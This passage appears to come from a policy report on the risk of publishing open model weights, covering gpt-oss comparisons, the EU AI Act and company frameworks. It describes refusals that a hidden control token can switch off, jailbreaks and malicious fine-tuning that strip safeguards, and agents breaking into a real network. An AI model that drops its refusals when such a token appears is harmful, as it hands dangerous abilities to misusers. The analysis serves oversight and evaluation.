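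The risk added by releasing a model's weights also depends on when they are released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed R1-0528, by an average of about three to five points on a set of automated tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the review, and OpenAI's follow-up tests suggested that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. The added risk of gpt-oss had therefore shrunk within weeks, although the model itself was as dangerous as before.

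This creates a problem when many developers reason this way. Suppose that a score of 50% on some test marks serious danger and that the best open model scores 30%. If each new release adds three points, every developer can truthfully say that its model barely advances the state of the art, yet the seventh release scores 51%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers weigh absolute risk as well. A developer could set a limit that applies regardless of what others have published, and use the added-risk argument only below it.

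Closed models are a weaker basis for comparison than open ones. The OpenAI team used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker might get from a closed service by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. But OpenAI can monitor o3 and shut accounts down, so an open model that is only as capable as o3 still gives attackers a way to use those capabilities without these controls.

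A short gap between open and closed models weakens the case for withholding weights in one way and strengthens it in another. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. With a gap that short, withholding a model may delay attackers only until someone else publishes a similar one. But open models also soon reach whatever level closed developers consider dangerous. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology when it released gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued.

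A developer cannot reuse the 2025 comparison for a model it publishes now. The cybersecurity results are especially out of date. In those tests no model could break through a simulated network without help, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's real network. If closed models have advanced that far, a developer who publishes an open model shortly behind them can argue that it adds little risk only by pointing to an equally capable open model. Delaying release by a few months can also be useful when defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities, even if a similar model is certain to appear later.

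### What rules and company policies require

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per training token. For Qwen2.5-14B, with 14.7 billion parameters and about 18 trillion tokens, that gives 1.6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. The strictest duties would therefore probably not apply to models like those in the token experiments, regardless of how they behaved when unlocked.

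Developers of models above the line can show that they comply by adhering to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to use safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and to take their release strategy into account. When they evaluate a model, they must try at least as hard as a realistic misuser would to bring out its abilities. The code also applies a version of the added-risk argument, exempting signatories from its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

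The code does not specifically address behaviour that a token can switch on. Its evaluation standard implicitly covers such behaviour, since someone realistically trying to misuse an open model would use the token if they knew it. But an outside evaluator can meet that standard only if the developer reveals that the token exists.

OpenAI's policy has a similar gap. It says that tests of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning. But someone with the control token can trigger unsafe behaviour already in the published weights without modifying the model. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning would probably expose the underlying ability anyway, but a company that did only what the policy literally requires, with a weaker fine-tuning attack, might miss it.

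OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models, and a refusal that depends on a control token cannot do this once someone else controls the token. OpenAI based its case for releasing gpt-oss on the fine-tuned model's limited abilities and did not rely on the model's refusals. By that standard, a developer whose unlocked model reached High capability would need some other safeguard before publishing the weights. Wallace and colleagues say new approaches will probably be necessary for open models at that level.

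Regulators and companies could close the gap with modest additions to existing rules. Developers would have to give evaluators every control token and mode label used in training, report the worst result across all of them, and state in the model card whether the training data included examples of the unsafe behaviour. A hospital or school downloading TinyR1-Safety-8B could then check whether the model was ever trained to write harmful replies.
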